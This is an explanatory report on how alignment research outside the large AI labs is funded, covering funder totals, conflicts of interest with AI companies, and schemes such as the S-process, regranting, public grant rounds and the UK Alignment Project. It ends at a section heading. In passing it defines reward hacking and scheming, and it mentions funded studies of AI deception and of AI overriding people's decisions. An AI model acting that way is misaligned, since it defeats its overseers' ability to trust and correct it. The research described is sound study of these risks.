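# Ways of funding alignment research outside the large AI labs: prizes, lotteries, quadratic funding, retroactive funding and fast grants

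## Who pays for alignment research outside the labs, and the ways of paying

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Some researchers study reward hacking, in which a system learns during training to get a high score without doing the task its designers had in mind. Others work on oversight, looking for ways to help people check AI work that is too long or difficult to judge unaided. Interpretability researchers examine a model's inner workings to find out how it reaches its answers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces much of this agenda to an earlier paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems for the field, and the underlying worry to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom.

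Companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ their own alignment researchers. Independent alignment research is done by people who don't work for these companies, whoever pays for it. Independent researchers include individuals living on grants, university groups, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research, FAR.AI and METR, which measures what AI agents can do and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, lists several more, along with two programmes, MATS and SPAR, that pair newcomers with mentors for a first project.

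Most of the money goes on people and computing. The labs compete for the same people, and Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that fundraising partly limits whom METR can hire, given the pay that AI companies now offer. Experiments on large models also need rented chips or paid access to a company's system. People changing careers need money to live on too. A physicist or software engineer may need months without other income before producing anything, and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, pays up to $200,000 for such a move.

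### How much money there is

Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects publicly, keeps the fullest public tally of funding, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The figures below come from its 1 November 2026 edition. They cover all of AI safety, including policy work, security and training as well as alignment research, with no separate figure for alignment.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | What the 2026 figure rests on |
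|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | an estimate from grants still under negotiation in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | a target in hiring material that Longview later took down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | its ceiling for all its causes together |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | its target, with over $60M mobilised by August |
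| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | its forecast for a first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | an estimate, with no published total |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | ten months of grants, scaled to a year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | a pledge of €50M over three to seven years |
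| Manifund | $6M | $8M | ten months of donations, scaled to a year |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | what the older fund had left when it closed |

The rows add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These sums are approximate because some money is counted twice, as when Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, and some is left out. Coefficient's public database omits its largest AI safety grant, and the table excludes government programmes. Nearly all of the 2026 column is forecast. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figure is the firmest, but the fund revised its total down by about $1.4 million within weeks of announcing it.

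Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder, accounting for nearly three quarters of the 2025 total and over half of the 2026 total. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a narrower count, covering technical safety, security and building up the field, of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation under Geoffrey Irving, which is two and a half times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2026 main round.

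The table lists more funders than there are separate sources of money. Coefficient's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Manifund reports that Moskovitz also gave $29 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, that its founding donor, Jaan Tallinn, gave $34 million, and that both men put money into Lightcone Commons. An applicant turned down by three funders may therefore have been applying for the same two donors' money, though different people read the proposal each time.

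Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, says that staff time is the main limit on its growth and that it will keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. This helps an established group with a large plan much more than it helps someone who needs $15,000.

A far larger sum may come from people who work at AI companies. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued at $112 billion at the offer price. Many of the company's 5,300 employees also have shares, and Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that roughly half the staff are in the company's donation-matching scheme. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe has estimated that the leading American AI firms could add at least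 $37 billion a year in intended giving.

These estimates of wealth and intention are a poor guide to how much money will reach alignment research. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The co-founders' pledges depend on the share price, and donors may prefer malaria nets or animal welfare. Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, but Olson notes that the company says the fund is for other kinds of giving and much of its safety research will stay in-house. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about 26% of OpenAI, has pledged $25 billion to causes that include defences against AI's harms, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The foundation has no application route for AI safety work.

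### Why the source of the money matters

Much alignment research examines the products of a few companies, and an unwelcome result can drive away a company's customers or attract a regulator. A researcher funded by that company has a reason to study something else or to soften the finding. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that outside evaluations usually happen because a company opts in or commissions and pays for them, so the company controls the terms either way. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) adds that technology companies also hold the data their critics need.

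Gifts from employees are harder to judge, because the company doesn't direct them but the giver owns shares whose value may fall if the research goes badly for the firm. Anthropic's safety policy requires that outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company. But Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of that policy, has noted that Anthropic staff could be a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. These gifts can skew the field even if donors give no instructions, because donors tend to support groups whose outlook they share. Transformer thought it unlikely, for example, that much of the money would reach PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development.

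The philosopher Leif Wenar told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, but that he would welcome AI staff spending money to improve their own industry, since that is what they know best. Anthropic's employees also don't all think alike. The argument against their money is based on incentives, and Transformer cites no case of a gift changing a finding. But a gift could soften a conclusion or keep a study from being proposed and leave little trace, so the lack of a documented case is weak reassurance.

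Organisations differ in how they handle financial ties to AI companies. Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some for-profit AI companies, but by default it donates the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the policy work it funds. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Pollard reports that the couple moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

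METR, which receives grants, has tightened its rule on donations from lab employees. Barnes had said it was open to gifts from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now takes no donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, though it still uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. FAR.AI caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its total, according to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*. Epoch AI's arrangement is looser: according to *Support us*, the research group is funded mostly by grants and donations but also has contracts with large AI companies, including Google.

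Funders can also pool their money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several foundations paid into the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, worth over $10 million, and the British government's Alignment Project also combines company and public money. Pooling weakens the tie between any one company and any one researcher, but the industry still has an interest in what the pool supports.

### The ways of paying

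Any funding scheme has to settle who decides, when the money arrives, and who bears the loss if the work fails. When the money arrives largely determines who bears the loss. Push funding is paid before the work, based on a proposal or a person, so the funder carries the risk. Pull funding is paid afterwards, based on a result, so the researcher carries the risk and needs savings or an employer in the meantime.

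In an ordinary expert grant, staff or invited advisers choose among proposals and pay in advance. Most of the money in the table is granted this way, often without an open competition. Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research, and Astralis takes no unsolicited requests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process is a variant that combines several evaluators' valuations into one allocation.

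In regranting, a sponsor gives each of several experts a budget to grant on their own judgement, without needing a committee's approval. Regrantors risk their reputations but not their own money, since the sponsor provides the funds.

With fast grants, as with conventional grants, an expert picks the projects and the funder pays in advance, but there is less paperwork and a shorter wait. BlueDot's rapid grants, of up to $20,000, take about 15 minutes to apply for and five days on average to decide. The funder accepts more failures in return for speed, and keeps each grant small.

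In a partial lottery, reviewers only check that applications are good enough, and a random draw picks the winners from those that pass. Reviewers no longer claim to rank the applications near the cutoff. The funder still pays before the work is done, so it bears the loss if the work fails.

In quadratic funding, many people make small donations to projects they choose, and a sponsor adds matching money under a fixed formula that gives more weight to the number of donors than to the size of their donations. Projects are paid after the donation round closes, whether the work is finished or only planned. If a project fails, the donors and the sponsor share the loss. The formula is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many donors.

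An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for reaching a stated goal. Judges, or sometimes a computer, check whether an entry has reached it, and entrants who fail cover their own costs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, is offering $5 million to $20 million for setting up inspections between rival AI labs. It will also consider grants to would-be inspectors, since some could not otherwise afford to try. In contests for ideas, by contrast, the sponsor rewards the best entries even when none of them solves the problem.

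Retroactive funding also rewards finished work, but no target is set beforehand. Judges pay for work that turned out to be valuable. This approach suits results that nobody could have specified in advance. Researchers cannot count on the money, however, so it is more useful for funding their next project than their first.

An impact certificate, a tradable claim on the credit for a project, is meant to fix that weakness. An investor buys it early, which gives the researcher money to work with, and a later funder may buy it from the investor if the project succeeds. The risk shifts to the investor, who will buy only if a later buyer seems likely to appear.

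### Was the work good, and would it have happened anyway?

To succeed, a funding programme has to pay for good work that would not have happened without its money. Economists and charity evaluators call the difference the money makes its counterfactual effect. A grant for a fine paper from a famous group may have no such effect, because another funder would have paid for it. A grant to a beginner can make a project possible that would not otherwise have existed, but the project may be poor.

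Papers are the easiest thing to count, but some useful work never becomes a paper. According to FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency*, the group may withhold results that would expose an unpatched flaw, and confidentiality agreements often prevent public comment on tests of unreleased models. Researchers who know that a funder counts papers can also cut one study into three, an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

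Citations seem closer to a measure of quality, since other researchers award them. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) compared AI papers by the funders they acknowledged. Papers funded by the largest technology companies were cited more, but they were also more insular and more likely to cite recent work. These companies have data, computing power and skilled staff that others lack, so a high citation count may partly reflect resources. Research communities also differ in whom they read. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) suspected that AI safety researchers have a prejudice that most good work comes from outside traditional academia. A much-cited paper may also contribute more to AI progress than to alignment. Epoch AI acknowledges that many of its own projects may help advance the technology.

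Later careers are the usual evidence for grants to newcomers, and the weakest on the second test. Suppose a fund pays 100 people to change career and 80 of them are working on AI safety two years later. If 65 of them would have done so without the grant, the grants caused only 15 of the changes, and the fund can't work that out from the figure of 80. The problem is worse for selective programmes, because they pick the people most likely to succeed anyway. Halcyon Futures, which helps to start new safety organisations, says it has supported 200 career transitions and that its projects have gone on to raise $500 million. Manifund lists these among the only results it publishes, and they come with no comparison group. Later funding also shows only that other donors were convinced, often by the same evidence.

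Applicants who narrowly missed out make a better comparison. In a $1 million round that grantmaking.ai, an offshoot of Manifund, ran in 2026, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications and 33 received money. At least 58 endorsed projects went without a grant from that round. Comparing their later results with those of the funded projects would give fair evidence of what the money did, though the 33 may have been stronger to begin with. Only a random draw among the endorsed projects would remove that doubt.

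## Grants chosen by experts: the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and regrantors

Expert grants fund most independent alignment research, so a prize or a lottery is worth adopting only if it does better than the experts or funds something they miss. Expert schemes differ mainly in how many people must agree to a grant. Some average a committee's scores, and others let one person decide alone.

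### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants to individuals and new groups from 2017 until August 2026. It began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The fund could support work on any risk to humanity's long-run future, but AI came to dominate its grantmaking. EA Funds, the arm of the charity that ran it, reports more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000. Most recipients were graduate students or early-career researchers, and the fund's managers commonly offered newcomers about 70% of what they might earn in industry.

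The managers worked part-time and spent most of their week on research or running organisations. One of them took the lead on each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Others could add scores, and the fund paid if the average cleared a threshold. The threshold depended on how much money the fund had, and rose from between 2.0 and 2.5 to 2.9. When donations to the field fell at the end of 2022, the managers raised it so far that 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would not have cleared it, so an applicant's chances depended a good deal on timing.

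In 2022 the fund received about 69 applications a month, or about 830 over the year. Manifund estimates that the fund made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, which suggests that it funded between an eighth and a quarter of applications. By early 2023 applications had risen to 90 a month, but funding did not keep pace. The fund's public database records only 20 grants in 2025, worth $1.2 million in total.

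There is little evidence of what the grantees produced. The managers published their reasons for many grants, but those reasons were predictions of what the grants would achieve. In 2023 one manager said that light internal checks had found grants for learning new skills useful in moving people into the field, and that the fund was arranging a fuller evaluation with outside groups. The closing announcement three years later included no results from that evaluation. EA Funds says that many strong organisations got their first funding from the LTFF, which is probably true, but it doesn't say how many projects came to nothing. The fund rejected more than 600 applicants in 2022 alone, so it had a large group to compare with its grantees.

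Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained the closure in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Few others paid for AI safety work in 2017, but by 2026 several funders had large programmes. Parikh and the other managers had other projects that seemed more valuable to them. The law also requires a charity to take special care over grants to individuals, companies and work close to politics, which included many of the grants Parikh most wanted to make. He found himself limiting what he considered to suit the charity's operations.

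Parikh's last reason concerns how expert funding should work. He thinks people who notice important ideas that others overlook are scarcer than evaluator hours, which many in the field see as the shortage. He also thinks full-time grantmakers are badly placed to notice such ideas because they lose contact with the work.

Unlike the LTFF, its successor has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. EA Funds opened the new Transformative AI Fund as the LTFF closed, promising quick replies, quarterly reports and grants typically below $150,000. The fund argues that people who wait too long for an answer take a safer job instead. The LTFF's median response time in 2022 and early 2023 was a reasonable 29 days, but one applicant in 2023 wrote twice in four months without getting a reply, and a manager apologised. Part-time experts may be better at judging research but worse at replying to applicants. Nobody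 can compare the two models yet, because none of the new fund's grants was public on 1 November 2026.

Parikh also chose not to pass on the LTFF's name. He thought its track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team had not earned that record. If he is right, donors can learn little about an expert fund from its past grants once its managers have left.

### The S-process

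The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses the S-process, short for "Simulation Process", which gives each evaluator a say over part of the money instead of averaging scores.

Each evaluator states, for every application, how much good the next dollar would do given what the project already has. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) calls this a marginal utility function. The value usually falls as the grant grows. The funder then states how much it values letting each evaluator direct the next dollar. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* (2021), evaluators also discuss the applications and adjust their figures. Software uses the figures from the evaluators and the funder to simulate what would happen if the funder delegated money in different ways.

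In a simplified example, a funder has $120,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, equally. They take turns allocating blocks of $20,000 among three projects. The table shows how much each evaluator values the first, second and third block a project receives, regardless of which evaluator allocated it.

| Project | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking study | 10, 8, 7 | 4, 2, 0 |
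| Interpretability tool | 5, 3, 1 | 7, 5, 1 |
| Theory paper | 1, 0, 0 | 9, 6, 3 |

1. Ana gives the first block to the reward hacking study, which she values at 10.
2. Ben gives a block to the theory paper, at 9.
3. Ana gives the study a second block, at 8.
4. Ben gives the tool its first block, at 7. A second block for the theory paper would be worth only 6 to him.
5. Ana gives the study a third block, at 7. She valued the tool's first block at 5, but Ben has paid for that one, and the next is worth 3 to her.
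6. Ben gives the theory paper a second block, at 6, ahead of the tool's second block at 5.

The study ends with $60,000, the theory paper with $40,000 and the tool with $20,000. If the funder had averaged the two sets of values and paid for the six best blocks, the study would still have received $60,000, but the tool would have had $40,000 and the theory paper $20,000. The theory paper gets more under the S-process because Ben is enthusiastic about it and Ana's indifference does not count against it. The tool gets less, although both think it fairly good. The split also depends on how much the funder trusts each of them. If Ben directed four of the six blocks, each project would get $40,000.

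This suits a field in which experts disagree about what is promising and a few projects may account for most of the value. It also lets one mistaken enthusiast fund a bad project. Evaluators also have some reason to hide their views. If Ana expects Ben to pay for the tool anyway, she can report a low value for it and spend her share elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", included in recent rounds, beside the human evaluators. Judging by its name, it averages their values, which would restore some funding to projects like the tool.

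### Speculation Grants and the 2026 round

Applications for the SFF's 2026 main round closed on 22 April, and the results came out on 30 September. Speculation Grants are for people who cannot wait that long. About 40 "Speculators" each have a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 for these grants, and together they can give away about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme started.

Speculators also help decide which applications are considered in the main round, because a Speculation Grant guarantees that the evaluators will consider an application. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has said that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one. In an earlier round, the SFF treated Speculation Grants already paid as an advance on the amounts the evaluators later recommended.

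In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main round, but it recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants. The estimates and evaluator numbers below come from the SFF, and the totals come from Manifund.

| Track | Evaluators | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $10M–20M | $13.49M |
| Freedom | 3 | $2M–4M | $31.22M |
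| Fairness | 3 | $2M–4M | $8.02M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | none given | $10.40M |

Almost half of the money went to grants recommended by the three evaluators on the Freedom Track, which the SFF had expected to be one of the two smallest tracks. Two of the round's twelve evaluators were anonymous, so outsiders cannot fully check the evaluators' ties to the grantees.

Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the rounds, wrote in September that the 2026 process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. SFC had also failed to carry through some grants that evaluators recommended. For 30 to 35 contested proposals, it had sought opinions from a panel of nine outside organisations. It has named four of the nine, including FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. SFC later admitted that it had wrongly said the panel could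 approve or veto grants, when the panel only advises.

SFC says it does not want to fund work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. On 3 October the SFF withdrew its recommendation for one alignment researcher because of public statements it found objectionable, after he had received a Speculation Grant. An evaluator in the S-process can back a project that every colleague dislikes, but the organisation that arranges the payment can still stop the grant for reasons other than the quality of the research.

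### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, announced Lightcone Commons in July 2026 as a less laborious version of the S-process with several funders. According to EA Funds, evaluators rank projects by priority, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and in what proportion. Funders who want the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one is distributing $10 million and another $2 million, and both want to support a $60,000 project, the first pays $50,000 and the second $10,000.

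Applicants also have less to do. The platform imported applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so a researcher can reach several funders with one proposal. It adds fees of 5% to each grant, including 2% for the evaluators. The first round looked set to distribute about $45 million, up from an early estimate of $15 million to $25 million. By 1 November, Lightcone Commons had not published a list of grantees. Its organisers hope to run a round every month.

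Invited "direct grantors" can pay a project immediately, and the next round repays them out of the first money it allocates to that project. A commenter on *When you donate can matter more than where* observed that repayment reverses a common incentive. A small funder normally avoids projects that a large one will support anyway, since its money would change nothing, but if the large funder will repay it, the small funder does best by finding those projects early. Another reader compared this to the SFF's Speculators. The recipient gets paid sooner, but the early funder has little reason to back work that the later evaluators would dislike.

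### Regranting

Manifund's regrantors can choose grants without anyone else's agreement. Manifund (2025) announced ten experts for its 2025 programme, each with a budget of at least $100,000. They include Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Joel Becker of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. A grant can reach the recipient's bank account within a week of the regrantor's decision. Regrantors can also approach people who have not applied, which most funds cannot easily do.

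Manifund advises regrantors to keep grants local, small and fast. "Local" means the regrantor knows the recipient through work or friends and the big funders do not. Manifund steers regrantors away from organisations that have already raised over $1 million and mostly avoids inviting existing grantmakers to become regrantors. It does all this to increase the grants' counterfactual effect.

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists every grant, so anyone can compare the advice with what happened. Twenty-two regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million. In the 2025 cycle, which ran until mid-2026, they made 146 grants worth $2 million. Many were tiny, such as $900 for a student to present interpretability work at a conference, but eight projects received more than half the money. Forethought, which studies how to handle a transition to superintelligent AI, received the most, $365,000 from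 five regrantors. Nanda had asked it to apply and gave $200,000. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, received $135,000 from four regrantors. Hobbhahn, one of the four, noted that he had meant to use his budget for individuals studying scheming, which is when an AI system pursues hidden goals.

The programme funds more than alignment research. The 2025 list includes software for interpretability researchers and experiments on reward hacking, but also $100,000 for a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI and $70,000 for a blogging fellowship. A donor who wants to fund only technical work would have to back particular regrantors, which Manifund allows.

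Manifund cites its biggest successes as evidence of its results. The lead example in its *Regranting in 2026* (2026) is Timaeus, a research group that started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four regrantors. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which then received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that its stake has grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting in total. This calculation treats a later grant as if it were a share price. Coefficient's decision is some evidence that Timaeus did good work, but the grant went to the merged organisation, which might have raised about as much without Timaeus.

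Tools that other researchers use are better evidence. Joseph Bloom, who had been working independently for six months, received $25,000 in 2023 and released SAE Lens, a software library for examining what goes on inside language models. Neuronpedia got its first funding, $2,500, in the same month, and DeepMind and Anthropic came to use it for interpretability research. In 2024 Dan Hendrycks gave $190,000 to a student-led project that paid consultants to write about 3,600 questions testing dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking. According to Manifund, these questions became the standard test for methods that try to make a model forget such knowledge.

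Manifund chose these examples afterwards, with help from an AI model that ranked the grants. Anyone who made 331 grants in a fast-growing field could probably point to a few successes. Manifund says it expects most grants to fail and a few to succeed well enough to justify the rest. That is reasonable for early research, but it makes skill in choosing grants hard to distinguish from luck until there are many more successes. Manifund acknowledges that its $335,000 for Apollo Research is a weaker example, because Apollo had already raised $2 million from larger funders.

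### A public round: grantmaking.ai

The usual complaint about expert funds is that outsiders can't see what they turned down or why. In the summer of 2026, grantmaking.ai ran a grant round in which applications were mostly public and anyone could comment on them. The donor Anton Makiievskyi put up $1 million for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and Manifund handled payment. The organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to allocate. According to *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the aim was to reach projects too small for the large funders and to let people with good judgement build a public record as evaluators.

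The round opened at the end of June, and the organisers promised decisions by 28 July. They screened out 143 of the 581 applications. Only 33, under 6% of the total, received money, with an average grant of $30,303. The three reviewers were Ryan Kidd, who runs the MATS training programme, Gavin Leech, co-founder of the consultancy Arb Research, and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and donor. If they had divided the 581 applications and spent an hour on each, the work would have taken each reviewer almost five working weeks, so most proposals probably got much less than an hour.

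Publishing comments may have changed the judgements. A reader of the launch announcement worried that reviewers would anchor on the first few comments or on recognisable names, and suggested collecting their initial opinions in private and comparing them with their opinions after discussion. The organisers replied that they had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another, decided against it for this round, and might do it later. They had already listed gaming and popularity contests among the platform's risks. It is a pity that they didn't try private scoring, because herding and independent agreement look the same in the published record, and the suggested comparison would have distinguished them with little extra work.

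The organisers had hoped to distribute about $1 million a month if the round went well. Three months after the round closed, they had not announced another.

### One judge, an AI model and AI-written applications

The Corrigibility Research Fund gave the fullest account of how an expert chooses grants. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, is its sole manager. A corrigible AI system accepts correction from the people responsible for it and, in Harms's broader sense, wants to help them find and fix its flaws. In its first round, which closed on 23 August 2026, the fund received more than 100 applications asking for about $2.5 million. It funded eight of them, for a total of $132,000.

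| Recipient | Project | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Kahn, who studied corrigibility for a graduate thesis | A test of corrigible behaviour, and training open models to show it | $35,000 |
| Jared Glover, founder of a robotics company | Mapping how models represent corrigibility internally | $20,000 |
| Florian Dietz, independent researcher | A separate channel for a model to flag its own misbehaviour | $20,000 |
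| Xuanyi Wang, philosophy graduate, and Shuo Li Liu, economist | A mathematical definition, with computer-checked proofs | $20,000 |
| Rubi Hudson, head of a new research group | Incentives for AI agents to prefer reversible actions | $20,000 |
| Alfaxad Eyembe, AI engineer | Games that demonstrate corrigibility | $12,500 |
| Ben Saudek, undergraduate | Training an open model to be corrigible | $3,000 |
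| Nick R., physician | A pilot study of AI overriding people's decisions | $1,500 |

Harms quickly rejected about three quarters of the applications. In a companion post from the Corrigibility Research Fund, he says he usually learned more from an applicant's history than from the proposal, and admits that this creates a "streetlamp effect", in which known people get more money than they should. His ideal recipient was a relative outsider who had shown an interest in corrigibility before the fund existed. Several recipients fit this description, but most had dealt with him before he decided. Kahn had been discussing corrigibility with him since March, Saudek had spent the summer writing about it, and Harms had invited Glover into his research group. Eyembe, and Wang and Liu, won with proposals they had revised after his feedback.

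Many applications were obviously written by AI, and Harms counted this against them. He recognised that applicants could have innocent reasons, such as weak English or a shortage of time, but an AI-written proposal could also come from someone who lacked the skill to see how bad it was, or from an AI agent whose owner had told it to find money. He regretted that the policy hurts talented outsiders but saw no way round it. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's call for founders of new safety organisations automatically filters out submissions that appear AI-generated. When anyone can produce a fluent proposal in minutes, funders learn less from reading one and have more reason to rely on the applicant's name and record.

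Some applicants cited Harms's own theory, Corrigibility as Singular Target, which holds that developers should train AI systems for corrigibility alone. He learned to distrust such citations because, in his experience, real alignment researchers tended to admit that they had only skimmed his work, while strangers who praised it often seemed to have learned from an AI model what the judge would like. Yet three of the eight grants, worth $58,000, went to projects that trained models on his theory or tried to formalise it. He also funded Hudson, with whom he is publicly arguing about what corrigibility means. Even an honest specialist judge will more easily recognise work along his own lines.

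Harms then compared his verdicts with an AI model's. After making private notes, he gave 93 applications, one at a time, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, along with a draft of his method, and asked it to rate each as very promising, promising or not promising. They gave the same rating in 73% of cases. In another 6% they differed only over how promising an applicant was, and in the remaining fifth only one of them saw promise. In those disputes Harms usually switched to the model's view, which happened in 13% of all cases. The model switched to his view in 4%, and he overruled it in 3%.

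Harms himself says the agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because rating every applicant "Not Promising" would have matched his ratings more often. The comparison was also not independent, since the model worked from his instructions, could sometimes see his email replies to applicants, and in the 4% of cases changed its rating only after he had added notes to the instructions. The model also looked for the wrong kind of fraud. It gave applicants credit when their code ran as described, whereas Harms worried about people who only pretended to understand the problem. In two cases it defended academics whose references to his work he thought were flattery. The exercise took about 13 hours and was most useful for prompting Harms to look again at people he had dismissed.

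No results from the grants are in yet, and Harms expects that some of the newcomers will not deliver much. He sees that risk as part of bringing people into the field.

### Insularity, conflicts of interest and missing criteria

Critics of expert funding say that a small circle of people decides who gets funded, and the lists of judges support this. All three grantmaking.ai reviewers are also Manifund regrantors. The writers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz evaluated applications for the SFF in 2024 and are now evaluators at Lightcone Commons, alongside Parikh and Habryka from the LTFF, Lundin from its successor and Richard Ngo, another regrantor. A researcher who applies to all these funders may therefore be judged by the same people more than once, which makes a second rejection weaker evidence against the work than it seems.

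Funders try to involve a wider range of people in choosing grants. Manifund looks for regrantors from different cities, fields and rival companies, and the LTFF's managers said they had deliberately chosen colleagues with different principles. Manifund also argues for spreading money among many part-time judges, because each knows of a few good opportunities that a professional would never hear about. The *grantmaking.ai* team thinks the field's main bottleneck is a shortage of grantmakers, while Parikh would rather have better ideas than more reviewing time. Both may be right, since a reviewer with more time would still miss an idea that no one choosing grants takes seriously.

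Personal ties are hard to avoid in a field this small. When the LTFF decided to spend most of its remaining $3.7 million through Lightcone Commons, where its own managers are evaluators, Lightcone waived its fees to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. One reader of EA Funds' announcement replied that a bigger problem than fees was that many recipients would be friends and former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought this was inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

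Regranting relies by design on ties between regrantors and the people they fund. Manifund told regrantors that it was less excited by a grant from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, to the MATS training programme than by grants to the trainees he mentored there, who had less money and were less visible. A mentor knows better than a committee whether a trainee is good, but also has the strongest reason to overrate them. As a safeguard, Manifund has regrantors post their reasons publicly, and some also declare their interests. This helps outsiders spot doubtful grants, but it doesn't show them equally good candidates who went unfunded because they never met a regrantor.

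Another criticism is that the experts don't judge by explicit criteria. The head of an AI policy group that Coefficient Giving, Longview and the LTFF had all turned down complained that the rejections came with no scores or benchmarks. He wanted funders to adopt written scoring sheets, like those he had used when allocating public money to homeless shelters, and to explain any departure from them. An LTFF manager replied that he doubted any functional fund had formal criteria. The critic then named several foundations that publish theirs. He had a stake in the matter, but he was right that such funds exist. Even a rough scoring sheet would make it easier to notice when evaluators favour people they know.

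Another grantmaker objected that applicants would aim at the published criteria instead of at good work, an example of Goodhart's law. Scoring sheets suit shelters better than alignment research, because an inspector can count clean beds. Harms's round partly supports the objection. He had explained his views on corrigibility at length, and then had to work out which applicants were repeating them back to him. He kept publishing them because he thought the openness was worth that drawback.

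## The UK's Alignment Project: an open government call part-funded by AI companies

The Alignment Project is a British government fund for alignment research, open to applicants from any country. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, launched it on 30 July 2025. It began with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its initial backers included Canadian public bodies, charities and investors, as well as Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and by February 2026 the total had reached £27 million.

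The £15 million, worth about $20 million, was a large sum for the field. By Transformer's count in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Coefficient Giving had put about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. But the sum was far less than the £59 million that ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research, had committed to a single programme called Safeguarded AI.

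Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million and covered all eligible costs. Grantees could also ask for cloud computing, for which AWS offered up to £5 million in credits, and an AISI researcher would advise them throughout. Companies could receive venture capital in exchange for shares. AISI wanted research on how to stop an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to, and on how to design systems that don't try. Hilton (2025) wrote in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that the team had deliberately favoured areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. This was partly an attempt to bring in people from outside the small circle that judges and receives most other grants.

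### From 800 applications to 60 grants

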